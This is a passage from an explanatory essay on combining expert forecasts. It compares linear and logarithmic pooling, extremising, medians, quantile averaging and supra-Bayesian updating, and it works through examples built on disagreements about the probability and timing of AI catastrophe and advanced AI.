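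Extremising roughly corrects for this when experts' information overlaps only partly. It also helps if individual experts report figures nearer to 50% than their evidence warrants. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews another reason, given by Baron and colleagues in 2014. Because the probability scale has ends, noise in an estimate near 1% can push it up a long way but down only a little, so noisy estimates drift towards the middle.

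The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in which no factor gives the right answer. Three players each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first player doesn't have the king and so gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. The second player doesn't have the king either and also says 50%. Anyone who hears both can work out that the third player has the king and will certainly win. But the pooled log odds are 0, so multiplying them by any factor still gives a probability of 50%.

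There are two reasons to be cautious about extremising forecasts of AI risk. Experts read the same papers and each other's arguments, so they probably have much less private information than the forecasters for whom extremising has worked. The usual formula also pushes away from 50%, which assumes that someone with no evidence would say 50%. If the common starting point is π instead, the pooled log odds should move away from the log odds of π. An extremising factor of 1.5 then lowers the pooled figure from 9.1% to 8.7% if π is 10%, but raises it to 24% if π is 1%. Anyone who extremises therefore has to decide what probability an uninformed person should give to an AI catastrophe, and A and B might disagree about that as well.

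The right factor also depends on how many experts there are. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) derives suggested factors by asking which does best in the worst case, when the person pooling the forecasts doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps.

### Splitting the question, updating, and zeros

Another way to choose a rule is to list properties it should have. The linear and logarithmic pools differ on three of them.

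**The pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities that the experts give to that event.** Philosophers call this eventwise independence. The linear pool has this property, but the logarithmic pool loses it when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose A and B split their figures by cause. A divides the 1% into 0.9% for an AI takeover and 0.1% for human misuse, while B divides the 50% into 5% for takeover and 45% for misuse. The linear pool gives 2.95% for takeover and 22.55% for misuse, which add up to 25.5% as before. The logarithmic pool gives 2.8% for each, and its total falls from 9.1% to 5.7% even though neither expert has changed their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

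The logarithmic pool can change a probability even when the experts agree on it. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both put the chance of a dry day at 50% but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. Pooling their probabilities for the three outcomes (dry, light rain and heavy rain) raises the chance of a dry day to 51.5%.

Dietrich and List see a practical advantage in eventwise independence because, without it, whoever draws up the list of outcomes can influence the result. But they doubt that it suits compound events, since a group's probability for "snow or wind" should arguably reflect what its members think about snow and wind separately. The same could be said of A and B, whose different views on the cause suggest that they disagree about more than the total.

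**The pooled probability should be the same whether the experts update on news before pooling or after**, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose a serious AI incident occurs, and A and B agree that such an incident is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by four, so A moves from 1% to 3.9% and B from 50% to 80%. The linear pool gives 41.9% if they update first, but 57.8% if they pool first and then update the resulting 25.5%. The logarithmic pool gives 28.7% either way, because multiplying everyone's odds by four adds the same amount to each expert's log odds, and therefore to the average.

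Extremising makes the result depend on whether the update comes before or after pooling. With a factor of 1.5, updating after pooling gives 11.3%, while updating before pooling gives 20.3% because the factor then enlarges the update too.

External Bayesianity prevents anyone from steering the group by choosing when to release information. But Elkin and Pettigrew question whether it is desirable, since news is also evidence about the experts. Suppose the incident had a probability of 80% if a catastrophe was coming and 20% if not. On those figures, A gave the incident a 20.6% chance and B gave it 50%, so B predicted it better and should gain weight. If the weights change in proportion to those two probabilities, A's falls from 50% to 29% and B's rises to 71%. The linear pool after the news is then 57.8%, the same as pooling first and then updating. On this view, the linear pool fails the test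 only when the person using it doesn't adjust the weights for how well each expert predicted the news.

**One expert should not be able to veto an outcome.** If A says 0% instead of 1%, the linear pool falls slightly, to 25%. The logarithmic pool falls to zero for any answer from B below 100%, however little weight A has, because zero to any positive power is zero. If B says 100%, the formula divides zero by zero and has no answer. Dietrich and List therefore define the logarithmic pool only for experts who give every possibility a probability above zero.

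In the AI Impacts survey, the middle 90% of answers started at 0%, so at least one researcher in twenty answered zero, and the logarithmic pool of all 1,321 answers is therefore zero. Most of those researchers probably meant "too small to bother with". An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. If 5% of the answers are zeros, replacing them with one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the pooled odds by 29%.

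| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Logarithmic pool, extremised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the other outcomes changes nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Updating before or after pooling gives the same result | Only if the weights change | Yes | No |
| A single zero does not decide the result | Yes | No | No |
| If everyone agrees on everything, so does the pool | Yes | Yes | No |

No pooling rule has every property one might want. Around 1980, Aczél and Wagner, and also McConway, proved that linear pools are the only rules that have eventwise independence and respect unanimous opinions. External Bayesianity requires that updating before pooling always give the same result as updating after. Madansky had shown in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights meets this requirement only if one expert has all the weight. So a rule that respects unanimity can have both eventwise independence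 and external Bayesianity only if it gives one expert all the weight.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the logarithmic pool satisfies all of the theorem's conditions, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. If A and B distinguish between kinds of catastrophe, they have at least three outcomes and the impossibility applies.

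### The case for log odds

Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded the research institute Epoch AI, recommends averaging log odds by default. He thinks the linear pool discards too much of a confident expert's knowledge. If A's estimate fell from 1% to 0.01%, A would be claiming to know something that makes a catastrophe a hundred times less likely. The linear pool would barely move, from 25.5% to 25.0%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 9.1% to 1.0%. Sevilla makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, where averaging the probabilities is correct.

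A reader who commented on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the linear pool, supported Sevilla's side with a simulation. A probability drifts up and down until the event resolves, and each expert looks at it once, at a random moment. All the experts are calibrated, but those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme figures. Since nobody knows when each expert looked, it helps to give extreme figures more weight, as averaging log odds does. That method beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

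Neyman's argument uses scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Neyman asks which pooled probability guarantees the largest improvement over picking an expert at random, whether or not the event happens. The answer depends on which scoring rule is used.

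The linear pool is the best choice for the Brier score. Picking A or B at random has an expected score of 0.615 if the catastrophe happens and 0.125 if it doesn't. The linear pool scores 0.555 and 0.065, an improvement of 0.06 either way. The logarithmic pool scores 0.826 if the catastrophe happens, which is worse than picking at random.

For the log score, the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest improvement over picking an expert at random. A random pick has an expected score of 2.65 if the catastrophe happens and 0.35 if it doesn't, and the logarithmic pool improves both by 0.26. The linear pool improves the score by more than that if the catastrophe happens but by only 0.06 if it doesn't, so its guarantee is weaker. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) confirms that averaging probabilities never does worse than a random pick on either score.

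Neyman expects averaging log odds to do better in practice under both scoring rules, and doesn't conclude that people should choose a pooling method to match the rule they will be scored by. The link between the two choices matters because both depend on whether someone thinks the difference between 0.01% and 1% is important. Someone who does should use the log score and average log odds, while someone who would round both figures to zero has less reason to.

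### The case for averaging probabilities

The main objection in *Average probabilities, not log odds* is that averaging log odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. Rescaling fixes the sum, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the other two, as it did when A and B split their figures by cause.

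The linear pool is also hard to manipulate, because no one in a group of ten can move the result by more than ten percentage points. Suppose ten experts all say 10%, and one of them changes to one in a hundred billion billion. The linear pool falls to 9%, while the logarithmic pool falls to 0.14%. Extremely low estimates are easy to write down and almost impossible to check, and in the logarithmic pool one careless or stubborn expert can cancel out nine careful ones.

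Sevilla illustrates the value of extreme estimates with an insider who knows more than everyone else, but this example assumes that the extreme estimate is the better informed one. If people know who the insider is, they should give that expert more weight whether they average probabilities or log odds. An extreme figure doesn't prove that an expert knows more. Suppose two experts predict the next twenty tosses of a coin. One considers every sequence equally likely, and so gives each about a one in a million chance. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance, and so claims to know something remarkable about the coin, even though 10% is the less extreme figure.

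One reader objected to averaging probabilities with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance that a ticket wins at one in 100 million, and a tenth person says one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain, while averaging log odds gives about one in 20 million. Someone replied with an example where the numbers are the same but averaging probabilities works better. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them calculate from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says one in ten. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing why the estimates differ.

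Averaging log odds is vulnerable to people who are too sure, while averaging probabilities is vulnerable to people who say 50% because they have no idea. A similar problem can arise with AI forecasting systems, since users often run the same system several times and combine the answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* considers what happens when a run fails and the software records 50% in its place. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the combined forecast drops by nine points when probabilities are averaged and by only four when log odds are averaged. For A and B, the choice depends partly on whether A's 1% or B's 50% is less likely to reflect real knowledge.

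Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem in favour of the linear pool: if a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, some alternative exists that every member expects to be more accurate. This gives little reason to prefer the linear pool's figure for this pair. For a single yes-or-no event, any figure between 1% and 50% is a weighted average of A's and B's with some choice of weights, so the theorem does not rule out 25.5%, 9.1% or 3.1%.

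They also describe a problem with the linear pool. Suppose a listener would adopt A's probability on hearing only from A, B's on hearing only from B, and the average on hearing from both. The two probabilities, a and b, vary from one occasion to another. Trusting A alone means that, on average, a times the outcome (1 or 0) equals a². Trusting the average means that the same quantity equals, on average, a(a + b)/2. The average of a² must therefore equal the average of ab, and by the same reasoning so must the average of b². It follows that (a − b)² is zero on average, so a listener who follows all three policies must expect A and B never to disagree. Snow Zhang has shown that many other pooling rules fail the same test.

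### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle answer. With an odd number of experts, the same person is in the middle whether the answers are stated as probabilities or log odds, so there is no need to choose a scale. The median also doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so neither a 0% nor a 99% can dominate. It doesn't help with only two experts, because the midpoint between A and B is 25.5% if we average probabilities and 9.1% if we average log odds.

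The median can be unstable when opinion divides into two camps. If 51 experts agree with A and 49 with B, the median is 1%. If two of A's supporters switch to B, it becomes 50%. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, is steadier. Dropping the ten highest and ten lowest answers gives about 25% before the switch and 26% after. Trimming doesn't work with only two experts, because dropping the highest and lowest answers leaves none to average.

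### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used data from a tournament in which more than 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical events. Averaging the log odds and extremising the result by a single fitted factor beat several widely used methods. Even without extremising, averaged log odds had better Brier scores than the mean or median probability.

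A forecaster later replied to Sevilla with a test on 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The test compared five methods, both with equal weights and with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted | Log score, recent forecasts weighted |
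|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of log odds, extremised by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities, not rescaled | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.368 |

Averaging log odds did better than taking the mean or median of the probabilities, but giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference. With equal weights, switching from the mean to log odds improved the Brier score by 0.008. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved the mean's score by 0.016.

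The method that did best, the geometric mean without rescaling, is incoherent. For A and B, it gives a 7% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of no catastrophe, which add up to only 77%. It probably did well because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes", and this method lowers every estimate. Sevilla at first suggested using it to correct for that bias, but withdrew the suggestion when he ran the test again and it no longer beat averaged log odds.

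The evidence for extremising also weakened over time. A factor of 2.5 made the log score worse, and Sevilla then found that 1.5 gave the best results on recent questions. But unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve them in hindsight. By the website's measure, its users were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early years would probably have been too large for later questions. When the forecaster chose the factor using the previous 100 questions and applied it to new ones, the results over about 200 questions were almost the same as for the median and plain log odds.

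*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a related explanation for why log odds did well. Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, and these crowds were underconfident, so any method that made their forecasts more extreme would have helped. Sevilla tested this by extremising both averages, each by the factor that suited it best. The Brier scores were then identical, and log odds kept an advantage only on the log score. Because he chose both factors in hindsight, this is weak support for log odds, but it suggests that their advantage comes mainly from extreme forecasts.

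Research from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled which average to use. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled thirty human forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments, and the median generally beat the mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten forecasts per question from an AI system and found nearly identical Brier scores for the mean (0.1140), trimmed mean (0.1142) and median (0.1138). Repeated runs of one system may not disagree enough for the choice of average to matter.

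Peng and colleagues studied 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups and learned the weights from earlier questions. In 11 of the groups, a linear pool of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and in all 16 the pool came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score. These figures describe the best of about 70 pairs per group, so a typical pair would do worse. Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Douven, in which rules that a computer learned from past forecasts beat all the classical averages. Both methods need a long series of resolved questions to learn from, and there are none for AI catastrophe.

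### Why this evidence may not apply to 1% against 50%

Satopää and colleagues used data from a tournament that mostly asked about events between a month and a year away. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers would lie between 10% and 90%. In that range the two averages hardly differ. For experts at 20% and 40%, averaging the probabilities gives 30% and averaging the log odds gives 29%. For A and B, the gap is more than 16 percentage points.

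Ordinary questions provide little evidence about which method is better. Suppose many pairs of experts say 20% and 40%, and the logarithmic pool is exactly right, so that 29% of the events happen. In the long run, it will have a better Brier score than the average of the probabilities, but its expected advantage per question is tiny compared with the random variation in scores. The experts would need to forecast about 32,000 independent questions for that advantage to reach two standard errors. If the pairs instead say 1% and 50%, and 9.1% of the events happen, as the logarithmic pool predicts, about 50 questions are enough.

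So a fairly small test could show which average works better for disagreements as large as A's and B's, but it would need 50 questions on which informed people stayed that far apart. Most tournament questions don't produce such splits, and when they do, one forecaster may have misread the question. Counting how often each method was on the right side of 50% wouldn't help either, because, as Tammet and colleagues point out, rules that give very different probabilities can lead to the same yes-or-no prediction. All three pooled figures for A and B are below 50%, so each would count as a prediction of no catastrophe.

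Even a good test on other subjects would show only which averaging rule suits the usual cause of large disagreements in those subjects. In some fields the person at 1% usually has better information, while in others the person at 50% has noticed a danger that everyone else missed. Nobody has a set of resolved questions that shows which kind of field AI risk resembles.

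## Combining whole ranges and forecast dates

Pooling A's and B's forecasts required only one number from each. C and D gave intervals for a date, which could fall in any year, so pooling their forecasts means combining two probability distributions. The linear and logarithmic pools extend to this case, and a third method averages the dates themselves. For C and D, the three methods give 90% intervals of roughly 2028–2058, 2028–2033 and 2034–2046, in that order.

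### From an interval to a curve

C puts 90% on the years from 2028 to 2032, but has not explained how that 90% is spread, or how the other 10% divides between earlier and later dates. Analysts usually assume 5% on each side and then choose a shape for the distribution. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) lists two popular ways to do this, which are to fit a standard curve or to take the distribution that adds as little information as possible to the stated percentiles. *Combining Forecasts*, a UK government paper, uses the first method, fitting a normal curve to each forecast and mixing the curves with equal weights.

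A normal curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. C's interval extends two years on either side of 2030, so its standard deviation is 2/1.645, or 1.22 years. D's extends ten years on either side of 2050, so its standard deviation is 6.08 years. All dates refer to the start of the year.

### Three ways to average C and D

The **linear pool** averages the heights of the two curves at every date. The result has two humps, a tall one around 2030 and a low, broad one around 2050, each with half the probability. D gives almost no probability to dates before 2030, so the pool reaches its first 5% when C's cumulative probability reaches 10%, at 2028.4. It reaches 95% when D's cumulative probability reaches 90%, at 2057.8. Just under 5% of the pool's probability falls between 2032 and 2040.

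**Quantile averaging**, also called Vincent averaging, takes the date by which each expert is, say, 5% sure that AI will have arrived, averages the two dates, and does the same for every other percentage. C's and D's 5% dates are 2028 and 2040, which average to 2034, and their 95% dates are 2032 and 2060, which average to 2046. Averaging the endpoints is therefore enough to get the combined 90% interval. On a graph of cumulative probability against date, the linear pool averages the two experts' curves vertically, while quantile averaging does so horizontally (Taylor and Meng, 2023, *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*). Both methods give a mean of 2040, but quantile averaging gives a 90% chance to 2034–2046, an interval to which C gives a chance of only about one in 2,000 and D gives 25%.

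The **logarithmic pool** multiplies the two curves' heights at each date, takes the square root and rescales. With normal curves, the result is another normal curve. If the experts' centres are μ₁ and μ₂ and their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, then

centre = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

variance = 2 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

C's standard deviation is a fifth of D's, so C's centre gets 25 times the weight of D's, and D has hardly any influence on the result. The pooled centre is 2030 + 20/26, or 2030.8, with a standard deviation of 1.69 years and a 90% interval from 2028 to mid-2033.

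These differences are large enough to matter for planning. The probability that AI reaches the agreed level before 2036 is 51% with the linear pool, 14% with quantile averaging and 99.9% with the logarithmic pool.

The logarithmic pool's result also depends heavily on the choice of curve. AI could be delayed for decades but can't arrive in the past, so a curve with a longer tail on the late side is arguably more realistic. One such curve treats the logarithm of the waiting time as normally distributed. Counting from the start of 2027, C expects a wait of 1 to 5 years and D expects 13 to 33 years. D is the more confident expert on this scale, because D's upper figure is only about two and a half times the lower one, while C's is five times. With this curve, the logarithmic pool gives 2034–2048. The averaged endpoints don't change, and the linear pool's upper end moves by only a year.

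### Two equally narrow intervals

Suppose a new expert, E, replaces D and gives a 90% interval of 2040–2044. C and E are equally confident, but C's range is centred on 2030 and E's on 2042. If both use normal curves, the logarithmic pool is centred on 2036 with the same standard deviation of 1.22 years, so its 90% interval is 2034–2038. Averaging the endpoints gives the same interval, yet C and E each gave those four years a chance of only about one in 2,000.

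The logarithmic pool does this because it multiplies the experts' curves, so the result is low at any date that even one expert considers nearly impossible. C's curve peaks at 2030, but that date is 12 years from the centre of E's curve, and the logarithm of a normal curve's height falls with the square of the distance from its centre. The year 2036 is six years from both centres. Both curves are very low there, but their product is far larger than at 2030. After taking the square root, the pooled curve is about 190,000 times higher at 2036 than at either expert's centre.

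Quantile averaging also places the combined forecast in the gap between the experts' ranges, but more simply. It averages the experts' dates, so a date near 2030 and one near 2042 give a date near 2036, whatever the shape of the experts' probability distributions.

The shape of the logarithmic pool depends on the tails of the experts' curves. If both curves fall off exponentially on each side, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance from each centre. Between 2030 and 2042, moving a year away from C's centre then adds exactly as much penalty as moving a year closer to E's removes, so the pooled curve is flat. With still fatter tails it has two peaks, like the linear pool. An analyst who fits normal curves only for convenience may therefore get a confident forecast of 2036 that neither the experts nor the evidence supported.

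If C and E treat their intervals as hard limits, every date gets zero probability from at least one of them, so the logarithmic pool is undefined. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference*, consider the linear pool more conservative because it keeps every value that at least one expert finds plausible.

### When the answer could lie in the gap

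Whether a date between the two intervals is believable depends on why the experts disagree. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue for using the linear pool when forecasts describe different possible futures, and quantile averaging when they are noisy estimates of the same future.

They tested this with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models forecast the total number of cases over a year. Two assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wanes, and all four assumed different transmission rates. If immunity lasted, the total usually ended up between 500 and 1,000. If it waned, the total could also reach 1,500–2,000. The quantile average had its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, where none of the models had one. The linear pool scored better than the quantile average on 84% of the simulated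 outcomes.

The assumption about immunity made little difference for the worst week of the epidemic, because the peak came before anyone's immunity had waned. So the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates.

The same distinction applies to forecast dates for AI. If C thinks current methods will be enough, while E thinks they will fail and a new method will take until the 2040s, the truth is probably close to one of their dates. If both extrapolate the same trend but disagree about its speed, the true speed could easily be in between, and so could the date.

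Even then, 2034–2038 is far too narrow. If AI arrives in 2036, C and E will each have missed by almost five of their own standard deviations, which should happen about once in a million forecasts if their curves are right. So anyone who expects AI in 2036 must think both experts were badly overconfident. But the pooled interval is this narrow only because C and E gave narrow ranges. If they were overconfident, those ranges should be wider, and so should the pooled interval.

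### Envelopes, intersections and trimming

Some rules combine the intervals directly. The **envelope** runs from the lowest endpoint to the highest, which gives 2028–2060 for C and D. It contains 95% of the linear pool's probability. Adding experts can widen the envelope but never narrow it, so one careless answer can make it too wide to be useful.

The **intersection** keeps only the dates that all the intervals share. For C and D it is empty. When intervals overlap, more disagreement makes the intersection narrower. If D had said 2031–2051, the intersection with C's interval would be 2031–2032, which looks like a precise forecast even though the two experts barely agree.

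**Trimming** also works on whole distributions. Howerton and colleagues drop the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value. When they added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate, the trimmed linear pool scored better than the untrimmed one on 69% of outcomes for the worst week. As with single probabilities, trimming doesn't help with only two experts. If ten experts agree with C and ten with D, it changes nothing, because it drops one from each side. The median again matches the side with a bare majority, so if eleven experts agree with C and nine with D, it gives C's 2028–2032.

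Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, warn students that averaging endpoints can understate the uncertainty when intervals are disjoint. They recommend thinking in terms of the linear pool and offer a shortcut for lopsided intervals, though they say there is "no silver bullet (yet)". The shortcut takes the distance from a central estimate to each expert's lower endpoint, squares these distances, averages them and takes the square root. The result is how far the combined interval extends below the central estimate, and the same steps with the upper endpoints give how far it extends above. For C and D, with 2040 as the centre, the shortcut gives about 2032–2055. This is meant to be a 90% interval, but it misses most of C's interval and holds less than half of the linear pool's probability.

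| Rule | C and D, normal curves | C and D, normal on log waiting time | C and E, normal curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2028–2058 | 2028–2057 | 2028–2044 |
| Averaged endpoints | 2034–2046 | 2034–2046 | 2034–2038 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2028 to mid-2033 | 2034–2048 | 2034–2038 |
| Envelope | 2028–2060 | 2028–2060 | 2028–2044 |
| Intersection | empty | empty | empty |

### Experiments on combining intervals

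People's 90% intervals are usually much too narrow, and this largely determines which rule for combining them works best. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed 90% intervals that 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students had each given for 20 quantities, such as the length of the Orinoco or the number of pharmacies in Germany. The individual intervals contained the true value only 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Park and Budescu repeatedly drew 64 people at random, split them into groups of one to 64, and combined the intervals within each group.

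Averaging the endpoints, or taking their medians, produced ranges that never came close to containing the truth 90% of the time. The envelope reached 100% in large groups but was then too wide to be informative. The best compromise was what Park and Budescu call Quartiles, a range from the lower quartile of the lower endpoints to the upper quartile of the upper endpoints. In a second dataset, 25 students gave 80% intervals for 48 quantities. Quartiles contained the truth 81.5% of the time in groups of eight, while averaged endpoints and medians never exceeded 65%.

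In a third dataset, a different method, the median, did best. Business students forecast the prices of 40 stocks, and their 90% intervals contained the actual price 82% of the time, so they were only slightly overconfident. Quartiles overshot the 90% target, and the envelope reached 99.4% in groups of eight. Park and Budescu suggest that the envelope may be the best choice for very small groups. Quartiles needs at least four people, so it can't be used to combine C and D.

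Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, also conclude that the best rule depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how correlated their errors are. Park and Budescu describe an earlier version of the work, in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage gave 90% intervals for five quantities one, two and three months ahead. Intervals made by averaging the endpoints were still overconfident, even in groups of 20. The envelope's hit rate approached 100%, but its midpoint moved further from the true value as the groups grew, while the midpoints from the other rules moved closer.

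Both studies also tested "probability averaging", with mixed results. Those results are poor evidence about the linear pool, although the two methods sound alike. The formula that Park and Budescu give averages the experts' variances but leaves out the distance between their midpoints, which the linear pool includes. For C and D, the formula produces 2033–2047.

Lyon, Wintle and Burgman (2015), in *Collective wisdom*, combined the results of 15 experiments and found that removing outliers and averaging the rest gave the most accurate estimates. More complicated methods that accounted for people's confidence did no better. Removing outliers doesn't work with only two experts, because nobody can tell which one is the outlier. Lyon and colleagues also measured accuracy only by how far the midpoint of the combined interval was from the truth, not by whether the interval was wide enough.

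The evidence is divided on whether to average probabilities or quantiles. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler proved that the two averages have the same mean and that quantile averaging always has the lower variance. Quantile averaging also did better in their comparison using growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. This fits with a known weakness of averaging probabilities (the linear pool): according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), the result is too wide when the experts' own forecasts have the right width. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases.

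Cooke reached the opposite conclusion from 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers. He tested whether the truth fell between the combined percentiles as often as it should. At the 5% significance level, quantile averaging failed in 28 studies and the linear pool in two. At the 0.1% level, quantile averaging failed in 15 and the linear pool in one. Only 26% of the individual experts passed the 5% test, so a rule that widens the result had an advantage.

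Cooke's data also include two studies with disjoint intervals, the closest match to C and D. The linear pool did well in both. Quantile averaging did well in one (p = 0.45) and very badly in the other (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰). The results differed because of where the true values fell relative to the experts' intervals, and Cooke points out that nobody could have known this in advance.

Studies in other fields don't settle which method is better. Taylor and Meng cite two studies of electricity prices that favour averaging probabilities, one that favours averaging quantiles, and a study of wave heights in which the two were about equally accurate. They propose averaging the curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal, and using past forecasts to set the angle. There are no past outcomes for setting the angle when the forecasts are about the arrival of advanced AI. Without them, the overconfidence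 in most of these datasets is a reason to prefer the linear pool to averaged endpoints, especially when the experts' intervals already suggest that at least one of them misses the true value.

### Which rules leave the conflict visible

Moving D's interval 20 years later, to 2060–2080, shows which rules give a wider range when experts disagree more. The linear pool's interval grows from 29 years to 49, and the envelope from 32 to 52. The averaged endpoints move to 2044 and 2056, still 12 years apart. With normal curves, the logarithmic pool shifts by less than a year and stays five and a half years wide. Cooke proves that the variance of a quantile average never depends on how far apart the experts are, and the variance formula for the logarithmic pool doesn't include their centres either. Someone who sees only the result of either rule can't tell whether C and D agreed or were decades apart.

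The intersection is empty, which makes the conflict obvious but gives no forecast. The linear pool shows the conflict as two humps, but an analyst who reports only "2028–2058" hides them, because that range could equally describe one person with no firm view. Reporting "2028–2032 or 2040–2060" shows both humps. Those two ranges hold 90% of the linear pool's probability in 24 years instead of 29, and they leave out the years that both experts thought unlikely.

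## Treating the experts' numbers as data

A pooling rule combines the experts' numbers, sometimes using weights. With equal weights, it gives the same answer whether A has studied AI for years or says 1% about every possible disaster. Some statisticians and decision analysts prefer to treat an expert's number as an observation, which they interpret according to how that expert tends to err. Similarly, if a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, anyone who knows this can subtract two degrees to get the correct temperature.

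In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Robert Winkler described the basic problem of a decision maker who knows little about some quantity, consults several experts and has to combine their answers into a single distribution. Peter Morris worked out a Bayesian answer in the 1970s, and Dennis Lindley and Simon French later developed their own models. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) traces the usual name for this approach, supra-Bayesian, to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa in 1976. The supra-Bayesian is a decision maker, real or imagined, who starts with a prior, treats the experts' stated probabilities as data and updates on them by Bayes' rule.

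### The general formula

Call the decision maker the listener, and let q₁ to qₙ be the probabilities that n experts state. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(q₁, …, qₙ | catastrophe) / P(q₁, …, qₙ | no catastrophe).

The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing from anyone. The two probabilities after them are the likelihoods of the stated numbers. Mulligan points out in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that, for a single expert, the listener has to judge how probable it is that this person would say this if a catastrophe is coming, and how probable it is if none is coming.

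Suppose the listener starts at 10% and thinks that someone like B would say 50% three times in ten if a catastrophe were coming, and one time in ten if not. Only the ratio of these two chances matters. Here it is 3, so the listener's odds go from 1:9 to 1:3, which is a probability of 25%. If B were equally likely to say 50% either way, the listener would stay at 10%. Easwaran and colleagues also allow for "anti-experts", whose confidence in a claim is a reason to doubt it, and suggest that most people know of a political pundit or film critic like that.

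A listener learns little from an answer they already expected. Mulligan imagines asking a conservative colleague whether a tax rise on the rich is just. A "no" is expected and changes almost nothing, but a "yes" would be real evidence. Similarly, a listener who is sure that A would say about 1% whatever the facts learns nothing from A's 1%, but would learn a lot if A said 20%.

With several experts, the likelihood covers all their answers together, so the listener needs a view on how the answers depend on each other as well as on how each expert errs. Pennock and Wellman (1999) note in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* that this means specifying a joint distribution over all the experts' beliefs.

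### Experts who started from the same probability

The calculation is simplest in the case that already gave A and B answers anywhere from 1% to 50%. Both experts, and here the listener too, begin at the same probability π. Each expert then finds evidence that is independent of the other's once we fix whether a catastrophe is coming. With o₁ and o₂ as the experts' odds,

posterior odds = o₁ × o₂ / (odds of π).

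Dividing by the odds of π keeps the starting point from counting twice. The table shows how the answer falls as π rises.

| Shared starting point | What A's evidence did to the odds | What B's evidence did to the odds | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | nothing | multiplied by 99 | 50% |
| 5% | divided by 5.2 | multiplied by 19 | 16% |
| 10% | divided by 11 | multiplied by 9 | 8.3% |
| 25% | divided by 33 | multiplied by 3 | 2.9% |
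| 50% | divided by 99 | nothing | 1% |

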